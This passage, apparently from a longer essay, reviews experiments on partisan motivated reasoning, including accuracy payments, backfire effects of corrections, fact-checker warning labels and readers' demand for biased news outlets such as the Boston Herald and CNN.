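Thaler's messages do not resemble newspaper stories. To test for motivated reasoning with realistic political information, Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used the order in which people receive it. A Bayesian who learns two facts ends up with the same belief whichever comes first. But party loyalty can affect how people read an argument only if they already know which side their party is on.

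The 1,500 participants, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, considered six real ballot propositions from American states. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show some people two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, and show others the reverse. Participants also read a reason to vote for or against the proposition, either before or after seeing the politicians.

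People rated reasons that matched their existing view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and an endorsement from their own party moved them more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. These results are consistent with motivated reasoning, but also with people sincerely thinking that their party backs better policies. In the test that could distinguish the two explanations, the endorsement mattered no more when people saw it before the reason, and the estimates were precise enough to exclude a large effect of order.

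Little and Nunnari then dropped the endorsements and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people assigned to argue for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Having a side to argue while reading apparently changed how they took in the information. Little and Nunnari tentatively conclude that arguing matters more than partisanship. A reader who sees criticism of her favourite site during an online argument may therefore treat it less fairly than one who isn't arguing.

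These results are compatible with Thaler's. A ballot measure with supporters in both parties gives people little reason to side with their own party, whereas Thaler's questions began by describing a political dispute. The order test also can't detect whether people's wishes had shaped their beliefs before the experiment.

Some researchers think partisans use their intelligence to defend their side, as the handgun problem in Van Bavel and Pereira's review seemed to show. Two studies that accounted for prior beliefs don't support this. *Reasoning about climate change* manipulated how much people deliberated. Deliberation appeared to make people rely more on party identity, but the effect disappeared once the analysis included their prior beliefs about the climate. Deliberation made people judge new arguments more consistently with those beliefs, whatever their party. *Bayesian or biased?* compared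 people's revised political beliefs with those of an ideal Bayesian and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to the ideal.

### Paying people to be accurate

Experimenters can also pay participants for correct answers. This should change the answers of partisans who are only expressing support for their side or not bothering to think, but not of those who sincerely believe what they say.

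Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, ran four such experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants judged 16 real headlines, half of them true, with equal numbers that appealed to each party. One false headline said that a White House chef had quit because Donald Trump ate only fast food. In the first experiment, half of the participants could earn up to a dollar for correct answers. Without payment, participants on average rated as true 1.91 more headlines that appealed to their own party than headlines that appealed to the other. With payment, the gap was 1.31, or 31% smaller. Payment also slightly improved discernment, the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones, and raised the average number of correct answers from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16.

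Nearly all of the change came from true stories that favored the other party. Participants paid a dollar accepted 52% of these as true, compared with 38% for unpaid participants. In the pooled data from all four experiments, payment did not significantly change belief in false headlines, and its estimated effect on belief in false headlines that favored people's own party was almost exactly zero.

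Payment might have changed people's answers without changing their opinions, if they were guessing what fact-checkers would say. To test this, the fourth experiment included an unpaid group who read that most people value accuracy and that sharing falsehoods harms one's reputation, and who expected feedback on their answers. This group accepted 44% of the other side's true headlines, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% in the paid group, so such guessing probably isn't the whole explanation. Some of the effect may come from effort, as paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline.

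Rathje and colleagues also report that payment closed about half of the accuracy gap between conservatives and liberals. Without payment, conservatives scored 9.3 out of 16 and liberals scored 10.9. The reported reduction compares paid conservatives with unpaid liberals. Payment also improved liberals' scores, so the gap would shrink by less if both groups were paid.

Paying people for accuracy is more likely to work on headlines that have already circulated, because partisans may have seen the correction and only need a reason to admit it. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, therefore wrote 20 short claims based on obscure academic findings with a political flavour, and reversed half of them to make them false. Their 1,344 American participants were unlikely to have seen any of the claims before. In the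 second study, participants earned $1.50 for each right answer and lost $1.50 for each wrong one, fifteen times the stakes of the first.

| Experiment | Payment | Share of the party gap that closed |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, experiment 1 | Up to $1 in total | 31% |
| Rathje and colleagues, experiment 2 | Up to $1 in total | 27% |
| Stein and colleagues, study 1 | 10 cents won or lost per claim | 34% |
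| Stein and colleagues, study 2 | $1.50 won or lost per claim | 22% |

Higher stakes did not narrow the gap further. In the second study, people's remaining bias cost them an average of $7.20 each, more than half of the bonus they could have earned. People also were not relying on politics only when they were unsure. In a third study, they could avoid any loss by calling a claim false, which an unsure participant should often have done, but a large gap remained.

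Unlike Rathje and colleagues, Stein and colleagues found that payment reduced belief in false claims from people's own side, from 52% to 42% in the first study and from 51% to 45% in the second. The reversed claims were new to everyone, so participants had not yet settled on an answer. Paid participants still believed their own side's false claims about twice as often as the other side's.

About a quarter to a third of the gap therefore seems to come from people who could have done better if they had cared to. The remainder is sincere, but loyalty may still have contributed to it. Stein and colleagues count as sincere both people who hold different beliefs and people who resolve a real doubt in their party's favour. Payment can't separate these two groups, because people who don't know that their wishes affect their judgement can't correct for it to earn a dollar. Thaler's participants also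 had money at stake, and they still leaned towards their own party.

### The outlet's name and the story's content

None of these experiments tested whether people believe a false story because a favourite outlet published it, but Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2019) did so directly in *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media*. In July 2017, while Republicans in Congress were trying to replace the Affordable Care Act, 3,932 American online workers read a short news excerpt about the new health care bills, with a CNN logo, a Fox News logo or no logo. In the accurate version, young adults could stay on their parents' insurance until they turned 26, as the bills provided. In the false version, they would lose it at 18. Participants then rated, from 1 to 4, the accuracy of the statement that coverage would end at 18.

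People who read the false version of the story were much more likely to believe the false statement, whatever their politics and whichever outlet they thought had published it. The text affected belief far more than the logo did, although the researchers had predicted that conservatives would more readily believe the falsehood from Fox News, and liberals from CNN. The one exception was that Democrats believed the false version slightly less when it came from Fox News, by 0.20 on the four-point scale. Republicans did not believe it less when it came from CNN, but the two parties did not differ significantly in this respect.

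With a Party Cues design, a large effect would have been hard to interpret, because loyalty to an outlet and ordinary confidence in its accuracy would both have made people more likely to believe it. The small effect here is easier to interpret, because it means neither had much influence.

Clayton and colleagues deliberately chose a provision that voters in both parties liked and a text with no political slant. This separated the outlet's effect from the content's, but it also left partisans with no party position to defend. Some participants may have treated the question as a check on whether they had read the excerpt, although the researchers cite evidence that this seldom distorts results. The experiment shows that partisans can judge a neutral story on its merits under a rival outlet's logo, but they might not do the same with an attack on their party's leader.

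*How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims*, a news report by Petrova (2026), describes two recent experiments with partisan stories by Diane Jackson and Jennifer Hoewe of Purdue University. Participants first picked an outlet from a list that stated each one's political leaning. They then read a randomly assigned liberal or conservative version of a story on pandemic mask mandates or critical race theory in schools, so the story sometimes contradicted the leaning of the outlet they had picked. Every version contained deliberate falsehoods. The first experiment used students and compared partisans with people who belonged to no party. The second used adults from across the country and compared strong partisans with weak ones.

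Partisans reported little mental effort when the story fitted the outlet, and they rated it as accurate and agreed with it. They reported thinking harder when the story clashed with the outlet, rated it as less accurate and disagreed with it. The effects were largest for strong partisans in the second experiment. Jackson and Hoewe suggest that surprise prompted people to think and helped them notice the errors.

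A simpler explanation is that partisans may have rejected stories that clashed with their outlet because they disliked the message, since most presumably picked an outlet on their own side. Every story also contained falsehoods, so the experiments can't distinguish readers who became better at spotting errors from readers who became more suspicious of everything. Including accurate stories would have separated the two. Petrova gives no effect sizes. The experiments do show how easily partisans accept false stories that match what they expect from an outlet they picked, and an outlet's regular readers are in that position every day.

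### Hostility and inattention

Party loyalty includes both attachment to one's own side and dislike of the other. Osmundsen and colleagues (2021) found that Twitter users who disliked the opposing party shared more false political news, and argued that hostility was the main reason. Other researchers think people share falsehoods mostly because they aren't thinking about accuracy when they share. Calianos, Seo and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in an experiment at Dartmouth College in May 2021, reported in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*.

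To change how people felt about their opponents, the researchers had them play a game for money with a supposed member of the other party, who was actually a computer program. The program gave half of the players $8 in each of two rounds and the other half nothing, with the player's party given as one of the reasons. Half of each group then judged the accuracy of a single headline, to remind them to think about accuracy. Finally, everyone rated from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share each of a set of true and false headlines. The main analysis covers 785 Facebook and Twitter users who said they share political news.

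Playing with a generous partner reduced hostility. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other was about 5 points smaller than among players who got nothing, a difference roughly equal to seven years of the gap's growth in the United States. But players with a generous partner were no less willing to share false news. Their estimated willingness was 0.12 points higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their feelings changed by only about 0.15 standard deviations, so the experiment can't rule out that a much larger change would affect sharing.

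Party still mattered a great deal to what people would share. Among players whose opponent gave them nothing, headlines that suited their own party scored about one point higher than headlines that suited the other party, whether the headlines were true or false. Meeting a generous opponent modestly reduced hostility, but those players still favoured their own side's headlines by at least 0.8 points.

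The evidence for inattention is not much stronger. The reminder increased the difference between willingness to share true and false headlines by 0.14 points, but the result is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It is also absent from the broader sample the researchers had originally planned to use, which included people who never share political news. In the narrower sample, the reminder worked about as well on strong partisans as on others, as one would expect if anyone can be inattentive.

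## Experiments that correct single false claims

People who want a false story to be true might believe it more after a correction. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported this reaction in *When Corrections Fail* and called it a "backfire effect". In autumn 2005 and spring 2006, they gave undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest mock news articles, each containing a politician's dubious claim. Some copies also had a passage contradicting the claim. The students then rated their agreement with the claim on a five-point scale.

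*Nudges in a post-truth world* describes the best-known experiment, in which students read an article quoting President George W. Bush implying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. The corrected version cited the Duelfer Report, which found no stockpiles and no active weapons programme. Conservative students who read the correction agreed more strongly that Iraq had had the weapons than those who didn't. In another article, Bush claimed that tax cuts increase government revenue. According to a press account on Nyhan's blog, about 35% of conservatives who read only the claim believed it, compared with 67% of those who also read the refutation. Liberals did not react this way to a correction about the Bush administration's policy on stem cell research.

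Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people who dislike a correction argue against it in their heads. If they think of enough objections, they end up with more reasons for their original belief than they had before. But Nyhan and Reifler thought people would give up a belief once the press and the public widely regarded it as discredited, and they report evidence of this from a later experiment on the Iraqi weapons.

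To see how the effect of a correction varied with students' politics, they fitted the equation

agreement = b₀ + b₁ × correction + b₂ × ideology + b₃ × (correction × ideology) + b₄ × knowledge.

Here *correction* is 1 for students who read the correction and 0 for the others, *ideology* is a seven-point scale from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative), and *knowledge* is a measure of political knowledge. The effect of the correction on a student is b₁ + b₃ × ideology. With invented values of b₁ = −0.3 and b₃ = 0.2, the correction lowers a very liberal student's agreement by 0.9 points and raises a very conservative student's by 0.3, which is a backfire. The equation assumes that the effect changes by the same amount at every step of the ideology scale, so the estimate for the most conservative students depends partly on how the other students reacted.

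### Attempts to repeat the result

The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for backfire on a much larger scale. In an early version of their research, described by the journalism institute Poynter (2016), 8,100 people read corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and Wood and Porter then tried a simpler wording of it. The published version covers five experiments, more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and reports no backfire from any of the corrections. They chose polarised issues and corrected politicians of both parties. In the mock articles, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders claimed that federal regulators had blamed fracking for polluting water supplies, and Donald Trump claimed that unemployment was really above 30%. Wood and Porter compared people by ideology, so a smaller group, such as the regular readers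 of one site, could still have reacted differently.

In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan accepted that backfire is extremely rare. By his count, it had appeared in only two of the five original experiments, and the 2010 paper had concluded only that corrections can sometimes increase misperceptions in the group most likely to hold them. But journalists and researchers had treated backfire as the main reason that false beliefs survive. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) points out that, if this were right, correcting false news could be worse than useless. In an experiment that Nyhan and Reifler ran with Wood and Porter after the 2010 paper, correcting a statement by Trump about crime reduced misperceptions among supporters of both presidential candidates.

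Even if corrections work, many false beliefs last. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still thought American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan argues that false beliefs last because the effects of corrections fade, politicians keep repeating the false claims, and corrections seldom reach the people who need them. After Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had returned to its earlier level. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy site also read the fact-check.

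A source label might avoid some of these problems because it appears beside every link to the site that a reader sees. But the reader would also have to accept a judgement about the whole site, which none of these corrections required.

### Noisy answers that look like backfire

An invented example shows why the false claims that people rated inconsistently seemed to backfire most in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' 2022 experiments.

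Imprecise answers can make some people appear more convinced after a correction that lowered everyone's belief. Suppose everyone's true belief in a claim falls from 6 to 5 out of 10 after a correction, and each answer is equally likely to be 2 points too low, exactly right or 2 points too high. The first answer is then 4, 6 or 8, and the second is 3, 5 or 7. One of the nine equally likely pairs, 4 followed by 7, shows a rise of at least 2 points, so 11% of people appear to have become more convinced. In a group that received no correction, both answers are 4, 6 or 8, and three of the nine pairs, or 33%, show such a rise. If the errors were only 1 point in either direction, nobody in the corrected group would show a rise that large.

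Swire-Thompson and colleagues used the same two-point threshold and found a similar pattern. In their first experiment, on average 13% of people who received a correction raised their rating of a false claim by at least two points, compared with 24% of people who received none. In the second, the figures were 14% and 25% (the article prints these in the wrong order, but its description of the result makes the correct order clear). A researcher who questioned only the corrected group would find that about one person in eight had become more convinced of a typical false claim, and might mistake them for a stubborn minority.

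Some of the rise in the uncorrected group is real, because people tend to believe a statement more when they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect), and every participant rated each claim twice. Comparing corrected people with this group could therefore make a correction look better than it is. Swire-Thompson and colleagues also compared what corrected people believed after three weeks with the uncorrected group's first ratings, made before they had seen the claims twice. The corrected people still believed the false claims much less. In the second experiment, they were more likely to believe one claim, that the British spread Marmite is mainly meat, but this difference was no longer significant after an adjustment for testing 21 claims.

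A claim's importance to people had no significant relation to its backfire rate, and strongly believed claims backfired less often, if anything. If backfire came from threatened loyalties, it should have been most common for claims that people cared about or strongly believed. Unfamiliar claims did backfire more, but people also rated them least consistently. With only 21 claims, it is hard to tell whether unfamiliarity or inconsistent ratings explain the difference.

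Noise affects studies that compare separate groups, as Nyhan and Reifler's did, differently from studies that question the same people twice. When groups are randomly assigned, noise doesn't favour backfire over its opposite, but it does make the results for small groups erratic. Researchers who test several groups on several issues may therefore find a large backfire by chance. This may have happened in 2005. Chance explains the backfire on Iraqi weapons less well, however, because Wood and Porter's early results also showed backfire on that issue.

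### Corrections of claims people have not heard

A correction may also be the first time a reader hears the false claim. Some psychologists worried that repeating a claim to deny it would make it familiar, and people would later mistake the familiarity for truth. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) tested this in three experiments with 1,156 participants in total, reported in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*.

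Prike and colleagues tested whether people who read only a denial come to believe the denied claim more than people who read nothing about it, as an earlier experiment by other researchers had suggested. In one of their fictional news reports, a Japanese football club drops its star winger before an important match, and the chairman says that the reason was not a failed drug test. Only some participants had already read that he was believed to have failed one. Everyone then answered open questions that gave them the chance to mention drugs, such as how the club could avoid the situation in future. Prike and colleagues did not find the suggested effect, either immediately or a week later.

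The third experiment used reports chosen to make readers doubt the correction, and this time it found some signs of backfire, although the evidence was mixed. The formula for incomplete trust can account for this. A chairman with something to hide is more likely to deny a failed drug test if there was one, so a suspicious reader may reasonably treat the denial as a sign that there was one. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* did not replicate an earlier backfire from leaflets that contrast vaccine myths with facts. The researchers had replaced single questions with sets of questions, which people answer more consistently.

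### The dispute over science corrections

Even if corrections rarely backfire, they might have no effect. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) combined 205 results from 74 reports and concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. It fell to 0.11 after they corrected errors in how they had coded the studies.

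Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, reply that the average is close to zero because it combines two different quantities. For example, people might rate a claim at 30 out of 100 at first, 70 after reading a false article, and 45 after a correction. The correction effect is the 25-point drop from 70 to 45, and the persistence effect is the 15 points that remain above the starting level. Chan and Albarracín gave persistence effects a minus sign and averaged them with the correction effects, which here gives (25 − 15) ÷ 2 = 5.

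If the correction had lowered belief only to 55, the average would have been (15 − 25) ÷ 2 = −5. Chan and Albarracín describe a negative value as a sign of backfiring, but belief in this example fell by 15 points, which is partial updating. When both quantities come from the same people, the average is above zero only if the correction removes more than half of the false article's effect.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares averaging correction and persistence effects together to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five pounds she had hoped to lose but didn't, and concluding that the diet had no effect. Analysing the two effects separately in the same data, Simmons found a correction effect of 0.48 standard deviations and a persistence effect of 0.39. Simmons advises against quoting even these figures, because the studies are too different to average and some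 may be flawed.

Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the combined measure in their published reply. Only 28% of the experiments reported both correction and persistence effects, so combining them let the researchers use more of the data to study their main question of when corrections work better or worse. They also suspect publication bias, because studies in which corrections failed seem to be missing from the correction effects, and studies in which false beliefs faded seem to be missing from the persistence effects. The combined results look more balanced.

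This defence of the measure is reasonable for comparing types of correction. It is less convincing for the average, because two opposite biases can cancel out and still leave it unclear whether a correction lowers belief. Chan and Albarracin estimate the correction effect at 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. If they are right about publication bias, the true effect is probably smaller.

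The two sides also disagree about how other researchers have interpreted the 2023 paper. Butler and colleagues checked 52 papers that cite it and counted 18 that use it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing to counter false claims about science. Chan and Albarracin counted six in the same 52.

Both sides accept that corrections reduce belief in false scientific claims but do not eliminate it. Chan and Albarracín write that they never suggested corrections had no effect. In October 2025, two weeks after the critique appeared, Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, a co-author of the critique, helped write *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association.

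### Whether it matters who makes the correction

Under the formula for incomplete trust, someone who distrusts the rater should give its verdict less weight. Martel and Rand tested this on Americans in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024). They first asked 1,000 people questions such as how often professional fact-checkers check the news fairly. Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, and Republicans who knew more about the news trusted them even less.

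*Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports the results of 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false headlines. Some rated how accurate the headlines were, and others how willing they would be to share them. A randomly chosen group saw warning labels on most of the false headlines.

| Effect of the warnings | All participants | Participants who distrust fact-checkers |
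|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | 27.6% lower | 12.9% lower |
| Willingness to share false headlines | 24.6% lower | 16.7% lower |

The warnings had about half as much effect on belief among people who distrusted fact-checkers, but they did not backfire. According to *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), a university press release, they worked even among the quarter of participants with the least trust in fact-checkers.

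Martel and Rand offer several explanations for why people respond to raters they say they distrust. Some Republicans may say that they distrust fact-checkers because their party's leaders do, without believing it themselves. A warning may also prompt people to look again at a headline and notice other signs that it is false. People may avoid sharing something that carries a warning to protect their reputation, although this explains the drop in sharing better than the drop in belief. Others may trust fact-checkers' skill but not how they choose what to check, so they could accept each verdict and still think that the fact-checkers are unfair to their side.

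In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) told some of their 216 American participants that warnings came from a "Blue Fact-Checker", which leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements false. Others read about a "Red Fact-Checker" with the opposite leaning, and a third group saw no warnings. Everyone rated the accuracy of 12 headlines, half of them false, from 1 to 7. Apart from the fact-checker's name, the warnings on false headlines were identical. The table gives the average ratings of the false headlines.

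| False headline favours | No fact-checker | Fact-checker from the participant's side | Fact-checker from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's side | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| The other side | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

Warnings lowered people's ratings of their own side's false headlines by about 1.5 points, with no significant difference between the two fact-checkers. Only the other side's fact-checker significantly lowered ratings of the other side's false headlines. Lee and colleagues suggest that a fact-checker seems more objective when it criticises its own side. If so, conservatives should give more weight to the Red Fact-Checker when it faults a conservative headline. They did rate these headlines somewhat lower with its warning (2.87) than with the Blue Fact-Checker's (3.19), but each group had fewer than 40 people, too few to measure a difference of that size reliably.

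The experiment probably understates the effect of distrust. The fact-checkers were invented, so nobody had years of resentment towards them. Their warnings came with an explanation of why the claim was false, which people could judge without trusting its author. The descriptions of the fact-checkers also dealt mainly with whom they tended to criticise and included no claim that they lied.

Research on other sources is more limited. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, a 2024 paper, finds that the few earlier experiments on who issues a warning gave mixed results. In *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, people believed a correction more when its author seemed expert and honest. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* (2025) reports that brief corrections by ordinary users had small effects in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom.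 Adding a link to a fact-check helped little.

People may also think less of anyone who says that something is false. In Stein and Meyersohn's *Whose Pants Are on Fire?* (2024), participants rated how likely eight political or economic claims were to be true, then each read a real fact-check that confirmed or refuted one of them. (This is Randy Stein, not the Stein who ran the payment experiments.) About 10% expressed strong distrust of a journalist who confirmed a claim, and about 22% expressed strong distrust of one who refuted a claim, according to Nieman Lab's *Readers are more suspicious of journalists providing corrections than journalists providing confirmations* (2024). A second study found the same pattern with advertising claims, such as whether a cooking tip saved time, so the effect isn't limited to politics.

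PsyPost reports that the pattern held for both liberals and conservatives, and that people distrusted the debunking journalist more even when the article had changed their minds about the claim. Participants found refutations more surprising and wanted more evidence for them. A Bayesian reader would be more suspicious of a surprising verdict, but the difference remained for claims that participants already thought might be false. Both the refutation and confirmation groups read a fact-check, so the experiments show that people trust a journalist less for refuting a claim than for confirming one, but not whether a refutation lowers the trust they had before reading it.

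### From one false story to a whole outlet

Freitag and colleagues' experiment on retractions measured how correcting a news story affects belief in the story and trust in the outlet that published it. The Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State. Among people who saw no correction, 63% thought the claim was accurate. This fell to 53% when a third party questioned the story on Twitter, and to 19% when the CBC retracted it. Trust in the CBC fell by much less, 0.06 points on a four-point scale after the third party's message and 0.11 after the retraction. Freitag and colleagues chose the CBC because Americans know little about it and have no strong feelings toward it, so the experiment can't show how loyal readers would react.

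Such a small loss of trust may be reasonable. In the earlier example, a good outlet gets 90% of its stories right and a poor one gets 50% right. A reader who thinks there is a 0.20 chance that her outlet is the poor one should raise that to 0.56 if she learns that a story picked at random was false. If a critic searched through 100 stories to find a false one, her estimate should barely change, because even a good outlet would almost certainly have published at least one. A reader could therefore accept every correction of her favourite site's stories and still trust the site, as long as she thinks critics went looking for the errors.

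An "unreliable" rating covers an outlet's whole output, so readers will believe it only if they trust the rater to have chosen a fair sample of stories. Some of Martel and Rand's participants may have doubted that fact-checkers choose fairly. Warnings on single headlines could work for these people even when a source label from the same rater fails.

Loyalty may also matter more for an outlet that people read every day than for the claims in these experiments, many of which were new to participants. The experiments measured what people believed, whom they trusted and what they said they would share, but not whether they kept reading an outlet after learning of its errors.

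## Experiments that tell people their outlet is biased or wrong

In online experiments with thousands of Americans, the economists Felix Chopra, Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth gave people true information about how an outlet had covered a story. They measured both what people thought of the outlet and whether they wanted news from it. People usually rated a biased outlet as less accurate even when the bias favoured their own side, but they generally lost interest in its news only when the bias favoured the other side.

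### Two articles in the *Boston Herald*

To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers needed an outlet that had covered similar news once selectively and once fairly. The only one they found was the *Boston Herald*, a slightly right-leaning newspaper with a print circulation of about 25,000. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of bills for Congress, studied a Democratic bill to raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour. It concluded that the bill would lift 900,000 people out of poverty, which suited Democrats, and eliminate 1.4 million jobs, which suited Republicans. The *Herald* reported only the job losses in an article on 26 February and both figures in another on 2 March.

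In the first experiment, which Chopra and colleagues ran in November 2021, 1,464 Biden voters and 1,235 Trump voters read both of the budget office's figures. A random half then learned which figure the February article had reported and which it had left out, while the other half learned that the March article had reported both. The wording never mentioned bias or accuracy, so participants had to draw their own conclusions. They could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter with the *Herald*'s top three articles on economic policy, which the researchers sent for a month. An unwanted newsletter is a small nuisance, so signing up shows more interest than saying "yes" to a survey question. After choosing whether to sign up, participants rated the newsletter's accuracy and political slant on five-point scales.

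The second experiment, a month later, reversed the direction of the bias. The budget office had estimated that a 2017 Republican health plan would cut the federal deficit by $119 billion and leave 23 million more people uninsured. The *Herald*'s article about the House version gave estimates of both the deficit and the number of uninsured. Its article about the Senate version gave only the number of uninsured, which favoured the Democrats. The experiment included 1,466 Biden voters and 849 Trump voters. Trump voters were harder to find because the survey platform, Prolific, had about six times as many active Biden voters.

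Chopra and colleagues also wanted a newspaper that people had no firm opinions about. Only 3.1% of participants had read the *Herald* in the previous year. In a separate survey of 500 people, 44% were unsure of its political leaning, compared with 8% for Fox News.

### What people believed and what they signed up for

The table compares people who learned of a biased article with people from the same party who learned of a balanced one. Changes in perceived accuracy are in standard deviations.

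| Voters and the bias they learned about | Change in perceived accuracy | Sign-ups after a balanced article | Change in sign-ups after a biased article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden voters, right-wing bias | −0.90 | 18.1% | −8.6 points |
| Biden voters, left-wing bias | −0.72 | 18.9% | −2.6 points (not significant) |
| Trump voters, right-wing bias | −0.17 | 16.2% | +0.5 points (not significant) |
| Trump voters, left-wing bias | −0.54 | 19.1% | −5.2 points |

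The newsletter's perceived accuracy fell in all four groups. Biden voters lowered their accuracy ratings nearly as much for left-wing bias as for right-wing bias. Trump voters lowered theirs three times as much for left-wing bias as for right-wing bias.

Sign-ups depended much more on the direction of the bias. Among Biden voters, learning of right-wing bias cut sign-ups almost in half, while learning of left-wing bias reduced them by an amount that could be due to chance. Trump voters signed up less after learning of left-wing bias, but learning of right-wing bias made almost no difference.

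Biden voters who learned of left-wing bias thought the newsletter considerably less accurate, yet nearly as many of them wanted it. They are the clearest example of perceived reliability falling much more than demand. Trump voters who learned of right-wing bias are a weaker example because their opinion of its accuracy hardly fell, so even a person who cared only about accuracy would have had little reason to turn it down.

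These results don't show a backfire effect. The biased article didn't lead any group to see the newsletter as more accurate, and no group's demand for it rose measurably. For Trump voters shown right-wing bias, the 95% confidence interval for the change in demand runs from a fall of 3.6 points to a rise of 4.5, so the experiment can't rule out a modest increase.

The sign-ups don't show full updating either. All four groups rated the newsletter less accurate, so readers who wanted only accuracy would have signed up less in all four. It is harder to tell whether people lowered their accuracy ratings enough, because one omission in one article is weak evidence about a newspaper. Trump voters may have been too lenient about the missing poverty figure, or they may have sincerely thought the job losses were the more important number.

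The comparison group makes it harder to tell whether the criticism backfired. Participants in that group learned that the *Herald* had reported both figures, which reflects well on it, so the experiments measure the difference between the effects of criticism and praise. Chopra and colleagues chose this design because people who are told nothing may become curious about how the *Herald* covered the report, and that curiosity could affect sign-ups. But without such a group, the experiments can't establish how many people would have wanted the newsletter with no information about the *Herald*.

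The evidence is also stronger for Biden voters than for Trump voters. The drop in Trump voters' sign-ups in response to left-wing bias is statistically significant after adjusting for participants' backgrounds (p = 0.03) but not in a simple comparison of averages (p = 0.09). The difference between responses to the two kinds of bias is significant at the 5% level for Biden voters (p = 0.02) but narrowly not for Trump voters (p = 0.07).

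### Weighing accuracy against agreement

To estimate how much each motive matters, Chopra and colleagues fitted a simplified version of the belief-confirmation model, in which readers enjoy agreement as well as accuracy. A person signs up if

u = ū + αs + βb + ε

is zero or more. Here ū is the general appeal of the newsletter, s is how accurate she thinks it is, b is how far she thinks it leans her way, and ε covers everything else about her tastes. The weights α and β show how much she cares about accuracy and agreement. The two experiments make it possible to separate them, because both lowered perceived accuracy but moved the perceived slant in opposite directions.

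For the whole sample the estimates are α = 0.241 and β = 0.345, so accuracy gets 41% of the combined weight. That is not significantly different from half, and Chopra and colleagues conclude that the two motives matter about equally. Biden voters' estimates (0.204 and 0.374) show how the model accounts for their choices. Right-wing bias lowered perceived accuracy by 0.903 and agreement by 0.849, which changes u by

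0.204 × (−0.903) + 0.374 × (−0.849) = −0.50.

Left-wing bias lowered perceived accuracy by 0.720 but raised agreement by 0.305, which changes u by

0.204 × (−0.720) + 0.374 × 0.305 = −0.03.

With left-wing bias, the pleasure of agreement almost exactly made up for the loss of accuracy.

A one-standard-deviation change in perceived accuracy matters about as much as a one-standard-deviation change in perceived slant, but this estimate is imprecise, and the confidence interval for accuracy's share runs from roughly 19% to 63%. The estimates for Trump voters are too imprecise to show that either motive mattered to them. Among Biden voters without a college degree, agreement seems to explain nearly all of the demand, while graduates weighed the two about equally. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

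The model also assumes that a reader always prefers more bias towards her own side. That is reasonable for a newspaper that many participants couldn't place politically, but it would be a poor assumption for a site like Gateway Pundit. Readers may dislike slant that goes beyond their own views, as they do in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model.

People seldom admit that they want news that agrees with them. After choosing whether to sign up for the newsletter, participants explained their choice in their own words. Many subscribers who had learned of balanced reporting said they wanted unbiased news. Subscribers who had learned of bias were 63% less likely to mention bias and tended to give generic reasons. But people who declined the newsletter were almost three times as likely to cite bias if they had learned of a biased article. A survey that asks people why they read a slanted outlet would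 therefore probably understate how much the slant attracts them.

### A false story from CNN

*Do People Value More Informative News?* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2019) tested how people respond to learning that an outlet published a falsehood, a more serious fault than leaving out a fact. In September and October 2019, 2,081 Americans read that the United States had pulled a high-level CIA spy out of Russia two years earlier, and that some outlets had falsely attributed this to the CIA's fear that President Trump would mishandle classified information. A random half then learned that CNN was one of those outlets. All participants could afterwards choose to read a CNN article about the Trump impeachment inquiry.

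Learning of the false claim lowered people's opinion of CNN. They rated the quality of its reporting 0.09 standard deviations lower, and the share who considered it politically unbiased fell 5.6 percentage points from 38%. But they were no less likely to want the article. Demand was 0.8 percentage points higher than the control group's 24%, a difference well within the range of chance.

| Participants | Change in demand for the CNN article | Standard error |
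|---|---|---|
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | +2.0 points | 2.6 |
| Everyone else | −0.3 points | 2.5 |
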